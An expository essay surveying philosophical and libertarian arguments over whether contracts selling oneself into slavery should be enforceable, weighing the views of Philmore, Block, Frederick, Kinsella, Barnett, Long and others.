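Philmore also argues that the ban on selling oneself makes the economy less efficient. Economists call an outcome Pareto efficient when nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. In the 1950s, Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu built a mathematical model of a competitive economy and showed that its equilibrium, where supply equals demand in every market, is efficient in this sense. In their model, people can trade every good today, including goods for delivery at any future date. Labour is one of those goods, so a worker in the model can sell all his future labour now.

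Ellerman (2015), in *On the Renting of Persons*, explains why efficiency seems to rule out any time limit on labour contracts. Suppose the law lets people sell their labour up to ten years ahead. If a worker wants to sell his labour for the eleventh year and an employer wants to buy it, both would gain from the deal, but the law forbids it, so the outcome is inefficient. The same argument applies to limits of twenty or thirty years, and so on until the worker may sell his labour for life.

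Christ, who taught at Johns Hopkins University, made the point in testimony to Congress. He listed the conditions under which private property and free contract lead to the best allocation of resources, and one was that individuals may "sell or mortgage their persons." He was not asking Congress to legalise this, and he evidently thought that freedom could be worth some loss of efficiency. Philmore took both the efficiency condition and the paternalist case for the ban from the same piece by Christ.

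Knight had noticed the problem earlier. In *The Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery*, Ellerman quotes several passages where Knight complains that workers cannot capitalise their earning power because no court will enforce a contract for future labour. In one, Knight writes that workers who could make such contracts would be more secure, "in the sense in which the slave has security." In another, he calls it a defect of our civilisation that people cannot pledge their future earning power to get resources for work under their own direction, though someone making that pledge wants something like a business loan rather than a master. Ellerman says he knows of no modern economics textbook that states what the efficiency result requires.

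Philmore goes too far when he calls legal self-sale a necessary condition for efficiency. Arrow and Debreu showed that an economy with all these markets is efficient if certain other conditions hold, but not that an economy missing one of them must be inefficient. If no worker and employer could agree on a price for labour to be done thirty years from now, a ban on selling it would leave nobody worse off.

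Real economies also lack many of the markets in the model, for reasons that have nothing to do with slavery. For example, nobody can order a haircut today for a rainy Tuesday in 2060. Some markets would cost more to run than they are worth, and others fail because buyers cannot check what they are getting. People cannot trade goods that nobody has invented yet, and unborn people cannot trade at all. Legalising self-sale would leave these gaps in place, and it might not even bring the economy closer to efficiency. When several markets are missing, opening one can make matters worse, which economists call the problem of the second best.

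A worker can also get much of the benefit of selling future labour by borrowing money. A student loan, for example, lets him spend part of his future earnings now and repay the loan from whatever job he likes. Lenders may refuse him if he has nothing to offer as security, so the ban on self-sale may still leave some poor people worse off. But if he might spend the money and leave, a buyer of his labour has the same reason to refuse him. The efficiency argument is strongest if sellers can be held to their contracts, but Philmore's contract lets them leave.

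Efficiency is a weak reason to prefer one system of labour to another. *Can Economics Rank Slavery Against Free Labor In Terms of Efficiency?*, published by the Mercatus Center, concludes that the standard tests of efficiency cannot rank slave labour against free labour. A market can reach an efficient outcome whether people start out enslaved or free. Even involuntary slavery can be Pareto efficient, because freeing the slaves would make their owners worse off. Economists can estimate the economic cost of banning self-sale, but they need another argument to show that people should have the right to sell themselves.

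### Readers who took the conclusion seriously

The same journal published a follow-up by Joan Callahan, *Enforcing Slavery Contracts: A Liberal View* (1985). According to Ellerman, Callahan agreed with Philmore's conclusions and tried to strengthen them, but noted that slavery contracts might be more useful in the Third World than in industrialised countries. Ellerman wonders whether Callahan was trying to answer his irony with more irony, or whether any position, however bizarre, can attract followers.

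The remark about poor countries fits Philmore's argument. A guarantee of food and shelter is worth most to people who might otherwise go without them. But those people are also least able to refuse a bad offer, or to pay damages if they want to leave.

Ellerman thinks the best response came from the political theorist Carole Pateman in *The Sexual Contract* (1988). She cited Philmore to show that basing relations between men and women on contract does not necessarily make those relations free, since contracts can also create what she called "civil slavery."

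Stephen Kershnar later defended slavery contracts without irony in *A liberal argument for slavery* (2003). He argues that people can waive their right not to be enslaved and that, given a general presumption in favour of free contract, the law should therefore allow such contracts, even though the results may not be desirable. His argument does not depend on Philmore's comparison with employment, so rejecting that comparison would not answer it. But to keep A enslaved after A changes his mind, B needs the stronger claim that A alienated the right rather than waived it.

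## The case for enforcing the contract against a seller who wants out

In *Toward a Libertarian Theory of Inalienability*, Walter Block (2003) argues that a person can sell himself outright, and that the buyer may then use force to keep him. He gives the case of a poor man whose child has a fatal disease that costs $1 million to cure. A rich man who has long wanted the father as his slave offers to pay in exchange for the right to order him about, and even to kill him for disobedience or on a whim. The father is willing, because his child's life matters more to him than his own freedom.

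The deal depends on what would happen if the father ran away. If his right to freedom is inalienable, the police will protect him from the rich man instead of returning him. The rich man can foresee this, so he will not pay, and the child dies. If courts will enforce the sale, the father loses his freedom and the child lives. Block adds that many libertarians would let a murderer become the slave of his victim's heir, yet would not enforce the father's sale of himself to save his child.

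Block has since retold the story with higher prices. In Vandenberg and Block's *The Case in Favor of the Voluntary Slave Contract*, a mother sells herself for $10 million. In Block's *Rejoinder to Kinsella on Ownership and the Voluntary Slave Contract* (2023), Block and fellow libertarian Stephan Kinsella each need $50 million to save a son. A trillionaire will buy both fathers, but only if he may legally kill them.

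These parents have a better reason to sell than Philmore's cautious worker, who could have bought a pension instead. They would be hard to call foolish, so the usual paternalist objection is weaker against them.

### Whether need undermines consent

The parent signs because the child will otherwise die, which may seem to make the consent worthless. Vandenberg and Block reply that the buyer did not cause the parent's predicament and is a "benefactor." By Nozick's standard the choice is voluntary, since nobody has violated the parent's rights. Vandenberg and Block are also right to distinguish an offer from a threat. A kidnapper who demands $1 million for a child has put the child in danger, but the rich man gives the parent a new option.

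However, consent under such pressure may be enough to make some bargains binding but not others. A captain who rescues a sinking ship did not cause the danger either. Maritime courts will award him a fair sum, but they can set aside an extortionate price that he obtained while the crew was in danger. A court could similarly let the rich man claim his $1 million back from the father without forcing the father to serve him for life.

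Randy Barnett objects on practical grounds that people would rarely agree to slavery without fraud, duress, incompetence or mistake. A court that enforced such agreements would therefore risk enslaving people who had never validly consented. Block replies that he cares about justice rather than the consequences of errors. He says Barnett's reasoning would also let the state ban consensual sex because it is sometimes hard to distinguish from rape.

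The comparison with a ban on sex is weak because such a ban would take something valuable from almost everyone, while a ban on slavery contracts would affect very few people. Block himself says his dispute with Kinsella over voluntary slavery has only theoretical implications. If hardly anyone would use these contracts, a small risk of wrongly enslaving someone is a good reason not to enforce them.

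### Whether a debt would serve as well

The father is too poor to afford a loan instead. Borrowing $1 million at 5 per cent interest over thirty years would cost him about $65,000 a year. His labour is also worth less than the price. At the same interest rate, forty years of wages at $30,000 a year are worth only about $515,000 now, so the rich man would lose nearly half his money even if he kept them all. He must be paying the rest for the power to command.

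Block is therefore right that a loan would not satisfy this buyer. But the story requires a strange buyer, one who will pay almost half a million dollars for mastery over the father and nothing simply to save the child.

The law also affects what buyers offer. A rich man who would have accepted ten years of ordinary work can demand a lifetime of obedience if he knows courts will enforce it. If courts refused to enforce lifelong contracts, some parents would therefore get better terms, but parents who met Block's buyer would get nothing. Block gives no evidence about which would happen more often.

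Vandenberg and Block also imagine a scientist who needs $50 billion to test a possible cure for cancer, and sells himself to someone as rich as Elon Musk or Jeff Bezos. They say that anyone who stopped the sale would be responsible for the cancer deaths that followed. In a footnote, they admit that several investors might share the risk instead, but they set this aside for the sake of argument. If the scientist could raise the money that way, he could still do the research after the sale was stopped.

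Even if slavery were the only way to save the child, the terrible consequence of refusing to enforce the contract would not show that the rich man has a right to keep the father once the child is well. Block bases that right on two principles, one about ownership and one about theft.

### Whether people must be able to sell what they own

Block's first principle is that owning something includes being able to sell it, so a person who cannot sell a thing does not fully own it. He says a man who may occupy land but not sell it is "merely a legal squatter." Block concludes that a legal system that refuses to enforce self-sale violates the seller's ownership of himself.

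The phrase "to that extent" makes the principle easier to accept but weakens the conclusion. A father who cannot sell himself may still have all the other rights of an owner, as the patient does with her painkillers. The principle does not show that people are entitled to the right to sell themselves, so Block needs a further argument for it.

In 2023 Block supported the principle with a story about a walk the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein took with his student Norman Malcolm. Wittgenstein jokingly "gave" Malcolm each tree they passed, on condition that Malcolm did not cut it down, do anything to it, or stop its previous owners from doing anything to it. Block thinks the joke shows what ownership requires. But Malcolm received none of an owner's rights. If he could have picked the fruit, pruned the branches and put up a fence, the tree would have been a real gift even if he could not sell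 it.

Block accepts that nobody can sell his will, but thinks this doesn't matter because a master never bought his slave's will. A slave-owner in Alabama in 1835, Block writes, got only the privilege of using violence against the slave without being punished for assault or kidnapping. The father likewise sells his right to object when the rich man beats or kills him. This clarifies what the rich man is buying but doesn't explain why the father cannot take back his permission.

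### Whether leaving is theft

Block argues that a seller who takes the money and leaves is a thief. If the father spends the $1 million on the cure, works for a week and escapes, Block says, he has stolen the money as surely as if he had broken into the rich man's vault. Block also makes a separate charge, that the father literally steals himself, since he is now the rich man's property.

The rich man handed over the money, and the father spent it as both of them intended. If the father never meant to serve, he obtained it by fraud. But if he meant to stay and changed his mind a week later, it is hard to say when he stole it. In that case he has broken an agreement and may owe the rich man $1 million.

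Kinsella (2013), in *Interview with Walter Block on Voluntary Slavery and Inalienability*, tests the charge of theft on an ordinary loan. Suppose a man borrows $100, promises to repay $110 in a year, and loses it all betting on horses. Block says he has stolen $110. Kinsella asks which $110, since the borrower owned the original $100 outright and never had the larger sum. Block then suggests calling the default "quasi-stealing," but still says the lender may take what he is owed in hard labour. Kinsella objects that Block calls the unpaid debt theft to justify the punishment.

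Kinsella is right about the loan. Someone who cannot pay his debts has not taken anything from his creditors' possession, and calling him a thief does not give them a new reason to lock him up.

Even if the father were treated as a thief, he would owe only what he took. Block says elsewhere in the article that a crime victim may demand what he is owed but may not insist that the criminal pay it personally. By that rule, if a charity offered the rich man his $1 million, plus something for the delay, he would have to accept it and let the father go. But Block would let the father buy his way out only at a price both sides accept, so the rich man could refuse even $10 million.

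The second charge would justify bringing the father back, since an owner is entitled to the return of stolen property. Block compares a runaway to a stolen horse. Vandenberg and Block add that the runaway commits the first act of violence by stealing himself, so the master who recaptures him is only defending his property. But the father can steal himself only if the rich man already owns him, which is what Block is trying to prove. Someone who thinks the sale didn't transfer ownership will say that the father still owned his body when he left, and that he owes a large debt.

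Vandenberg and Block also argue that if sellers may change their minds, no contract will be safe. If Joe buys a car from Pete for $5,000, neither can reverse the sale simply because he regrets it. But Pete has nothing left to do once Joe drives away, so a court can enforce the sale without forcing anyone to work. The father, however, must obey the rich man every day for the rest of his life.

Courts might sometimes be right to force people to work, though. Block imagines that Bob is walking a tightrope 200 feet up and has hired Dave to hold a net below. Halfway through the performance, Dave starts to leave. Block says that Bob's agents may force Dave to stay if the contract provides for it. If the contract says that Dave will only forfeit a bond, Bob has no other remedy.

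Most people would agree that someone may stop Dave, but they would probably think so whatever the contract said. Dave has put Bob in danger of death, and holding Dave to his job for a few minutes will prevent Bob's death. The rich man is in no such danger when the father leaves, and he wants to hold the father for life.

Block would enforce contracts outside emergencies too. In 2003 he was prepared to have an opera singer with laryngitis dragged onto the stage. He thought one well-publicised case would teach people to put escape clauses in their contracts. That may work for singers, but the father cannot ask for an escape clause, because the rich man will not pay if there is one.

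### People who might want a life of obedience

Block's father sells himself for the money and would rather be free. Frederick (2014), in *Voluntary Slavery*, instead considers people who might want to be slaves. He takes the term "natural slave" from Aristotle, who thought most non-Greeks were natural slaves and that others could enslave them against their will. Frederick rejects this theory and uses the term for anyone whose most fulfilling life would be as another person's slave. He does not know whether such people exist, but he thinks they might and describes five types.

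The dutiful slave takes pride in perfect service, like Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. The weak-willed slave also wants to serve, but knows he will quit when it gets hard. He needs a master who will stop him, much as an addict may want clinic staff to ignore his pleas for drugs. The anxious slave could make good decisions but finds making them unbearable. The refractory slave finds fulfilment in rebelling against his master, and the masochistic slave finds it in pain or humiliation.

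Frederick argues that nobody can know in advance which life will suit him. A person has to guess, test the guess by living that way, and try something else if it is wrong. Frederick calls this search each person's "essential personal task," and he derives three rules from it. People may try any life that they think might fulfil them, as long as they respect the other two rules. They may not use someone else for their own ends unless that person agrees because he sees a possible benefit. And their experiments may not substantially harm other people's chances of a fulfilling life.

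The second rule forbids enslaving people without their consent, and the third forbids lifelong slavery contracts even with consent. Someone may enjoy obedience at twenty-five but find it intolerable at forty. If his master can refuse to release him, the slave can no longer look for a life that suits him, while the master keeps the life he wants.

Frederick objects that letting the slave leave whenever he likes would be "just play-acting at slavery." It would be no use to the weak-willed slave, who needs someone to hold him to his choice. Frederick therefore proposes enforceable contracts for a fixed term of up to "say, five years." Only the master could end the contract early. When the term ended, the slave could renew it or leave.

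As safeguards, Frederick would forbid the master to kill the slave and require the slave to give away all his property before the term starts, so that nobody takes a slave just to rob him. The law could also require the slave to meet, at his own expense, someone trained to challenge his decision.

Requiring the slave to give away his property could make it harder for him to leave. After five years he would have no savings and no home, and he might renew the contract because he had nowhere else to go. His renewal would then be poor evidence that he found slavery fulfilling. It would be safer for a third party to hold his property until he returned.

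Frederick's argument does not apply to Block's father, who is not trying to discover whether slavery suits him. It also rules out part of what Block's buyer wants, which is the power to kill the slave.

### How long a term may last

Frederick does not explain why he chose five years. He accepts that a slave who discovers his mistake will lose some time, but says that the loss is relatively short and unavoidable if people are to experiment with slavery. That argument justifies a term only as long as the experiment requires.

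Someone who realises after six months that she is not a natural slave has already learned what she wanted to know, but a five-year contract makes her obey for another four and a half years. A one-year contract would release her after six more months, and someone who enjoys slavery could still serve five years by renewing it four times. The shorter term therefore protects people who guessed wrong, with little inconvenience to the rest.

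Frederick could reply that the term must be long enough to include times when the slave wants to leave and cannot. This is a good reason to reject a weekend contract, especially for the weak-willed slave. But most people could learn in much less than five years what it is like to be unable to leave. His argument supports a term of some months, or perhaps a year. Justifying a longer term would require evidence that people often hate slavery for the first year or two and are later glad that someone held them to the contract.

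The refractory slave gives another reason for short terms. He says his slavery is unjust and keeps trying to escape, even though this is the life he wants. Someone who had made a terrible mistake would say and do the same things. Neither the master nor a court could reliably tell the two apart, so a contract that forces the refractory slave to stay will also trap the person who made a mistake. The only safe test is to let both go and see which one comes back.

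In *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, Andrew Sneddon gives a different reason for limiting these contracts. He distinguishes making an autonomous choice from governing oneself, and argues that protecting self-government can justify limits on autonomous choice. A contract for a few months does much less damage to self-government than one for life. Sneddon's argument is easier to accept when someone sells himself for spending money than when he does so to save his child's life, like the father in Block's example.

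### What the master may do

Block and Frederick agree that a master may not order a slave to commit crimes. Block argues that a seller can transfer only the rights he has, and he never had a right to harm other people. Block also allows a contract term that bars the master from ordering the slave to return the purchase price. But his rule against criminal orders mainly protects third parties, and it does not protect the slave from a master who wants to beat him.

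The table compares their contracts with Philmore's.

| | Duration | Permitted orders | Use of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | For life, unless the master agrees to release the slave | Anything that does not violate other people's rights | The master may confine, beat and recapture the slave, and may kill him if the contract allows it |
| Frederick | A fixed term of up to about five years, which the slave may renew | Anything lawful | The master may compel and recapture the slave but may not kill him |
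| Philmore | For life, but the seller may leave and pay damages | Work, with the safeguards of an ordinary job | None to keep the seller at work |

### Slavery in place of punishment

Kershnar's defence of slavery contracts includes one in which the seller receives no money. In *A liberal argument for slavery*, he suggests that the state, or someone acting for the victim of a crime, might give up its claim to punish an offender harshly if the offender agrees to become a slave. Kershnar denies that the offender's consent must be involuntary or irrational, and he does not think the contract clearly exploits the offender.

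A prisoner facing execution could have good reason to accept slavery instead. But unlike the father's buyer, the state controls the alternative. If it benefited from slave labour, it could threaten harsher sentences to get more people to agree. The bargain is therefore fair only if the original punishment was just.

If the punishment was just, the offender had already forfeited his liberty, or even his life, before he signed anything. If he breaks the agreement, the state can punish him as it first intended without claiming that he sold himself. This makes Kershnar's case easier to defend than Block's, but it gives little support to selling oneself in general, because A and the sick child's father have committed no crime.

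## Libertarian arguments that a person cannot be sold

When Block defended voluntary slavery in 2003, he could name only one other libertarian, Nozick, who agreed with him. His libertarian opponents accept that people own themselves and that the state should not protect adults from their own choices. They therefore need a reason, other than harm to the seller, why a contract to sell oneself into slavery is not binding.

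### Contracts as transfers of ownership

Murray Rothbard and Williamson Evers argue from the nature of contracts that a person cannot be sold. On their title-transfer theory, a contract binds only because it transfers ownership of something, not because someone made a promise. Kinsella (2003), in *A Libertarian Theory of Contract*, applies the theory to everyday deals.

In a simple sale, such as a dollar for a chocolate bar, neither the buyer nor the seller needs to promise anything. Each gives up what they own on condition that they get what the other is offering.

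In a loan, the two sides transfer money at different times. Suppose a bank lends Jim $1,000, and in return he agrees now that $1,100 of his money will become the bank's in a year. If he has the money on that day and keeps it, he is holding the bank's property, and a court can take it from him. If he has nothing, Kinsella says, nothing passes to the bank, because nobody can transfer money that does not exist. The contract can provide for this by giving the bank a claim on whatever Jim earns later.

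Work is different because a worker transfers no property. When Karen hires Ethan to paint her house, she agrees that $3,000 will become his on a certain day if he has painted it. If she wants more security, he can agree that a sum of his money will become hers if he has not. A court can enforce either payment, but it cannot force Ethan to paint.

The theory appeals to libertarians because they allow force only against someone who has attacked another person or taken his property. Someone who promises to attend a friend's concert and then stays at home has done neither. Common-law courts usually enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return, but they accept something as small as a peppercorn, and Kinsella doubts that a peppercorn can turn a broken promise into an attack. Courts sometimes also enforce a promise because someone reasonably relied on it, such as a student whose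 grandfather promised to pay her college fees. Kinsella calls this circular because he thinks it is reasonable to rely on a promise only if courts will enforce it. That goes too far, since people often reasonably rely on their friends' promises without thinking of courts. But he is right that reliance alone does not explain why anyone may use force.

Rothbard uses a broken engagement to test the rival view that promises themselves are binding. If one partner backs out after the other has started paying for the wedding, he argues, a court that enforced promises would have to order the marriage. The court could instead award the cost of the wedding, so the example counts only against forcing people to do what they promised. It still counts against B's claim, because B wants a court to force A to do what A promised.

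### Whether the will can change hands

Rothbard imagines that a man named Smith agrees to obey every order of the Jones Corporation for the rest of his life, and later wants to leave. Rothbard argues that Smith cannot hand over control of his body and will, so no title passed to the company. The company has only a promise, which Smith may have a moral duty to keep but no court should enforce. Rothbard says the same of a volunteer soldier who deserts.

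Rothbard adds that voluntary slavery contradicts itself. As long as Smith obeys willingly, he is not a slave, and once the company has to force him, his service is no longer voluntary. Block answers the first half with the example of a kidnap victim whose spirit is broken and who shovels coal for his captors without complaint. The man is still a captive, so Block is right that willing obedience does not make someone free. Block answers the second half by saying that the force is voluntary too, because Smith signed a contract that allowed it. This only restates the disagreement, since Rothbard denies that a signature can settle what Smith wants years later.

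Evers argues that people's right to make contracts comes from their ownership of their wills, so they cannot use that right to destroy that ownership. Block replies that Evers assumes what he has to prove. The principle that a right cannot be used to destroy what it depends on is also doubtful, because a climber must be alive to exercise his right to climb, yet he may attempt a climb that will probably kill him.

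Block has several replies to the claim that a person cannot part with his will. One is that a frontal lobotomy can remove it, and that one day a pill may turn people into zombies. If so, he says, only a lack of technology prevents it now. But a lobotomy destroys the will without giving it to anyone, and Block himself says later in the article that selling one's will would be like selling a square circle. His rich man would also gain little from the operation, because he wants to command the sick child's father, and a man without a will cannot take orders.

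Block's other replies are stronger. He says the dispute is about whether B may use force on A's body when A tries to leave. Kinsella, who agrees with him on this point, compares slaves with animals. People own horses, even though a horse moves its own legs and its rider can only steer or threaten it. A convicted robber also keeps his will, but his jailer may still lock him up. A could therefore keep his will and still have no right to leave, which is enough to defeat Rothbard's argument.

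Block also notes that Rothbard calls it fortunate that present law agrees with him about Smith. Calling it fortunate implies that judges could have decided the other way, and Block concludes that the sale must therefore be possible. Block is right that the law can treat Smith as sold, but this does not show that the law should do so.

The title-transfer theory alone cannot settle the matter either. Block accepts the theory but says that A did transfer something, his own body. Rothbard has trouble denying this, because he also says that people own their bodies and that owning a thing implies the right to make contracts about it. Kinsella points out that anyone who could transfer his body could also make any promise enforceable, by agreeing that his body would become the other person's if he broke the promise. So the view that promises do not bind already assumes that people cannot sell their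 bodies, which needs its own defence.

### Orders to harm someone else

Barnett (1986), in *Contract Remedies and Inalienable Rights*, argues that courts should order performance more often than they do, making it the normal remedy for breach unless the parties have agreed to money instead. But he makes an exception for personal services, where he thinks people can transfer only a right to money if they fail to perform. He gives four reasons why the right to control oneself might be inalienable.

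One argument draws on the philosopher Arthur Kuflik. Suppose A has agreed to do whatever B says, and B tells him to beat up C, a stranger. If the contract is valid, Kuflik observes, A "has no right to object, let alone to refuse." But C has a right not to be hit. A therefore violates B's rights if he refuses and C's rights if he obeys.

Barnett holds that valid rights cannot conflict in this way. He takes the idea from Nozick and Hillel Steiner, who require rights to be compossible, meaning that everyone can exercise his rights without violating anyone else's. So one of the two rights must be invalid. C cannot have lost his right through a contract between two other people, so B never had a right to A's complete obedience.

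If rights do conflict and C's simply outweighs B's, B has lost something she was entitled to, and A might owe her compensation for not beating C, which is hard to believe.

Block answers that a master may give only lawful orders, a rule he bases on Locke's principle that "nobody can transfer to another more power than he has in himself." B's order to beat C therefore has no more authority than the same order from a stranger with a gun.

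In a passage Ellerman quotes, Locke used similar reasoning to deny that a man can enslave himself to someone who may kill him. Block can accept Locke's principle but reject this conclusion, because he thinks people have a right to kill themselves. Ellerman also complains that Locke and Blackstone dropped their objection once the contract had limits and a milder name. Block adds a limit too, but it protects C and gives A no added protection.

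Barnett anticipated Block's reply. He says it avoids the real issue, which is whether A can transfer his right to control himself and to respect C's rights, which he had before he met B. But he concedes that an agreement to obey only lawful orders would survive this particular argument. The argument therefore rules out a promise of unlimited obedience, but Block can keep his contract by limiting it to lawful orders.

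The limit raises the question of who decides which orders are lawful. Suppose B tells A to load a neighbour's tools into her van. She says she has bought them, but A thinks she is stealing them. If B decides, A must load the tools whenever she claims they are hers, and Barnett's conflict returns. If A decides, he can refuse any order he believes to be criminal. A court could settle the question, but it might not do so before B wants the tools loaded.

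A therefore has to decide for himself first, and a court can judge his decision later. Soldiers are in much the same position. They must obey lawful orders but refuse an order to shoot prisoners, and a court martial may examine what they did. Block seems to accept this for slaves, since he writes that A "still owns his will" and deserves punishment if he attacks C. He also suggests that only B would be responsible if A were no longer a moral agent. But A could tell a lawful order from a criminal one only if he were still a moral agent, and Ellerman bases his case against self-sale on that kind of responsibility.

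A slave who may refuse an order to rob the neighbour is still a slave, because he must get up at four in the morning if told to and cannot leave. But the right to judge his orders gives him little protection if his master can punish him before anyone hears the case. Block would let B confine A, and even kill him for disobedience if the contract allowed it. If B killed A for refusing to load the tools, the main witness to her order would be dead. To protect people like C, A would need a way to reach a court and safety from punishment until it ruled. B would then have much less power than the rich man in Block's example wants to buy.

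### Control that the seller keeps

Barnett has another argument that applies even to lawful orders. Suppose A gives B the right to use force on him if he disobeys. Barnett says a right to control something cannot pass to someone else if control of the thing itself cannot. Someone who sells a car can hand over control of it, but A cannot hand over control of his arms and legs. Because A can still resist B, Barnett concludes that he keeps the right to resist her and that B cannot have a right to force him.

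Block objects that rights and abilities are different things. A woman is less able to fight off an attacker when she is asleep, but she has the same right not to be attacked. He thinks Barnett comes close to saying that might makes right. Barnett denies this in a note, saying that he is describing which rights people can transfer, not claiming that they have only the rights they can assert.

The note answers Block's charge, but Barnett's inference is still weak. A tenant whose lease has ended can lock the landlord out, and a robber can struggle with the police, but neither has a right to. If being able to resist does not preserve a right to resist in these examples, it is unclear why it should in A's case.

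Barnett accepts that drugs or brain surgery might remove someone's control over himself, an objection he found in Kuflik. He suggests that a person who chose this would commit a kind of non-fatal suicide, or "zombicide," and that the master would become his guardian, legally responsible for him. But a promise to have the operation would not be binding, so the patient could change his mind until the surgeon began. Barnett also finds it hard to see why a master would value a slave who had lost the power to resist.

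### Duties to oneself and the risk of error

Barnett also considers whether people owe it to themselves to live a good life or pursue happiness. If they do, a person who gives up the means of doing so is entitled to take them back if he changes his mind. Barnett cites John Stuart Mill, who thought that we let people run their own lives for the sake of their freedom, and that a person who sells himself defeats that purpose.

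Block replies that libertarians recognise enforceable duties only towards other people. The father who sells himself to save his child may also be doing what morality requires. Block also thinks the argument is paternalistic. Barnett disagrees because it denies everyone the same option, but Block answers that a law against eating crisps would be paternalistic even if it also applied to the person who made it.

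Block is right about the crisps, but the comparison applies to a law forbidding A to serve B. Barnett's argument only requires courts not to enforce the contract against A, who may go on obeying B for as long as he likes. If A later asks to leave, a court that lets him go is granting his request.

Title-transfer theory lets people transfer money much more freely than their bodies. Nothing in Kinsella's account prevents A from agreeing that most of his future wages will become B's if he leaves. A would then be free to go but might be unable to feed himself. Barnett suggests that people cannot transfer so much property that they have too little left to survive, and that this could justify a limited form of bankruptcy law. Title-transfer theorists need some such limit, because otherwise a penalty clause could keep A from leaving almost as effectively as force.

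Barnett's remaining reason is that courts might enslave people who never validly consented. This reason does not depend on any theory of what people can transfer, so it would still count against enforcement if his other arguments failed.

### Why a body differs from an ox

Kinsella's article appeared in the same journal issue as Block's. He had commented on drafts of Block's article and gave him the idea of the zombie pill. Kinsella rejects Rothbard's argument about the will but agrees with him that nobody can sell himself. He starts from the question of why an owner can transfer anything at all.

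Kinsella says that people come to own external things by taking something unowned and marking it as theirs. Because they chose to acquire it, they can also choose to abandon it. If a farmer lends his ox to a neighbour and then gives up ownership, the ox becomes unowned, and the neighbour who already has it becomes its owner. Kinsella sees an ordinary transfer as abandonment in favour of a particular person. He compares the owner to a man in a tree with a loaf of bread, who can drop it for any passer-by or throw it to a friend.

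Nobody acquires his body in this way, because nobody exists before he has a body. Kinsella concludes that a person cannot abandon his body merely by deciding to, and so cannot transfer it. When A signs the contract, he consents in advance to B's use of force, but he can withdraw that consent later because he has not attacked her. In an earlier article, Kinsella says that telling someone "I agree to be your slave" is no more an act of aggression than telling her "You are ugly."

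Block sees no sharp difference between owning a body and owning other things. He says people can abandon their bodies too, by suicide or zombicide. He also borrows the libertarian philosopher Hans-Hermann Hoppe's argument that anyone who argues about rights needs a body to speak with and a place to stand, and infers that rights over bodies are no more important than rights over things. But Kinsella argues that people come to own the two differently, which could be true even if both were equally important. Suicide is also a poor comparison with abandoning an ox, since the neighbour can still use the ox.

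A better objection is that people can often give up things they never chose to acquire. Many people get a nationality at birth and can renounce it as adults. A woman did not choose to acquire her kidneys, but she can donate one. Kinsella could reply that the kidney becomes an external object once a surgeon removes it, and that she may change her mind until then. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that her consent is revocable, which the argument about oxen and bodies was supposed to explain.

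B's best answer is that A took her money. Kinsella can accept that A owes some of it back if the contract says so. He holds that a worker who accepts advance payment and then refuses to work is a thief only if he still has the money and will not return it. A gave the $200,000 to his sister, so by this standard he is a debtor rather than a thief, and B has a claim on his money but not on his body. Kinsella made the same point in his recorded 2013 debate with Block, using the example of the gambler who could not repay his loan.

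Kinsella weakens his position by making exceptions. He agrees with a later book by Barnett that passengers may stop an airline pilot from parachuting out mid-flight. He would also allow force against someone who backs out of an agreement to donate an organ, if the patient relies on it, and against someone who enlists in a volunteer army at a time of peril and then tries to leave. Block says that a right with such exceptions is not really inalienable, and that Rothbard, who would let the soldier desert, is at least consistent.

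Barnett answers the pilot case well in his 1986 article. A pilot who jumps out of the plane endangers his passengers, which is wrong whatever the terms of his contract. Barnett suggests that a better comparison is a pilot who lands safely at the wrong airport, where the question is whether anyone may force him to finish the trip. The organ donor case is harder for Kinsella, because he says elsewhere that people rely on others' statements at their own risk. The soldier case is also harder, because the soldier did not create the danger he is running from.

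Kinsella still defends the theory, which he restated in a working paper for a handbook of Austrian economics (Kinsella 2024). In *Richman on Inalienable Rights* (Kinsella 2026), he combines it with the claim that one generation cannot bind the next. He cites a 1789 letter in which Jefferson told James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living," meaning that each generation may use it but must pass it on. Jefferson calculated that constitutions should expire after about nineteen years, so the American one should have lapsed around 1808 unless people renewed it. But Jefferson's point does not require any right to be inalienable, only that nobody may consent for someone else, which Nozick also believed. If liberty is inalienable, even the people who signed a constitution could also withdraw their consent.

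### A duty the buyer cannot escape

Long gives a different reason in an article that first appeared in Formulations (1994). He asks what it is about B that requires her to respect A's rights, whereas philosophers usually ask what it is about A. Following Aristotle, he thinks that treating people justly is part of living a fully human life. B's duty not to coerce A therefore depends on what she is, so A cannot release her from it by signing a contract.

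This argument might seem to rule out boxing too, since a boxer releases his opponent from a duty not to hit him. Long can answer that B's duty is not to coerce A, and that nobody coerces a boxer who wants to be in the ring. Once A wants to leave, B can keep him only by coercion. Block would say that A agreed to the force three years ago, so it is not coercion. Long therefore has to show that coercion means forcing someone against his present will. He can argue from his own theory that if B's duty is to treat A as a human being who makes decisions, she can hardly meet it by ignoring his decision to leave.

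Long's argument relies on an account of what makes a human life good, not on a story about oxen or a claim that the will cannot be transferred to another person. Block thinks libertarians should take no position on what makes a life good.

### How criminals can lose an inalienable right

If liberty is inalienable, it may be hard to explain how a convicted robber can lose it. The libertarian George Smith argued that the robber cannot, because forfeiting a right is a way of alienating it. He concluded that even a murderer keeps his right to life, so the state may not execute him. A year later Smith admitted that this reasoning would also rule out fines and imprisonment, and that he was unsure what to do about it. Kinsella replied that, to be consistent, Smith would have to condemn even self-defence.

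Block argues that none of his opponents can call liberty inalienable, because they all think that robbers can forfeit it. He draws two diagrams, one in which forfeiture is a kind of alienation and another in which the two are separate. He thinks he wins the argument in the first case and calls the second a tie.

People can lose a right through wrongdoing even if they cannot transfer it by consent. A negligent driver, for example, can lose his licence but cannot sell it to his neighbour. Steiner once offered a more general proof that no right can be inalienable, but *Infinite Regress and Hohfeld* (2015), a comment in the journal *Ethics*, argues that it fails.

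Block's opponents must still explain why liberty, like a driving licence, can be forfeited but not sold. Kinsella says that someone who uses force on another person without consent cannot consistently object when his victim uses force in return. This is a good reason to treat the robber differently from A, who has only signed a contract. But Kinsella also says that the victim in effect owns the robber. If so, a body can get a second owner even though nobody ever acquired it, and the fact that A never acquired his own body cannot be what stops him from selling it.

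Long avoids this problem in cases of self-defence. He says people have no duty to refrain from defending themselves, so an attacker never had a right that they refrain. The attacker therefore loses no right when his victim hits back. Punishment needs a further argument, because a robber in prison a year later is no longer attacking anyone.

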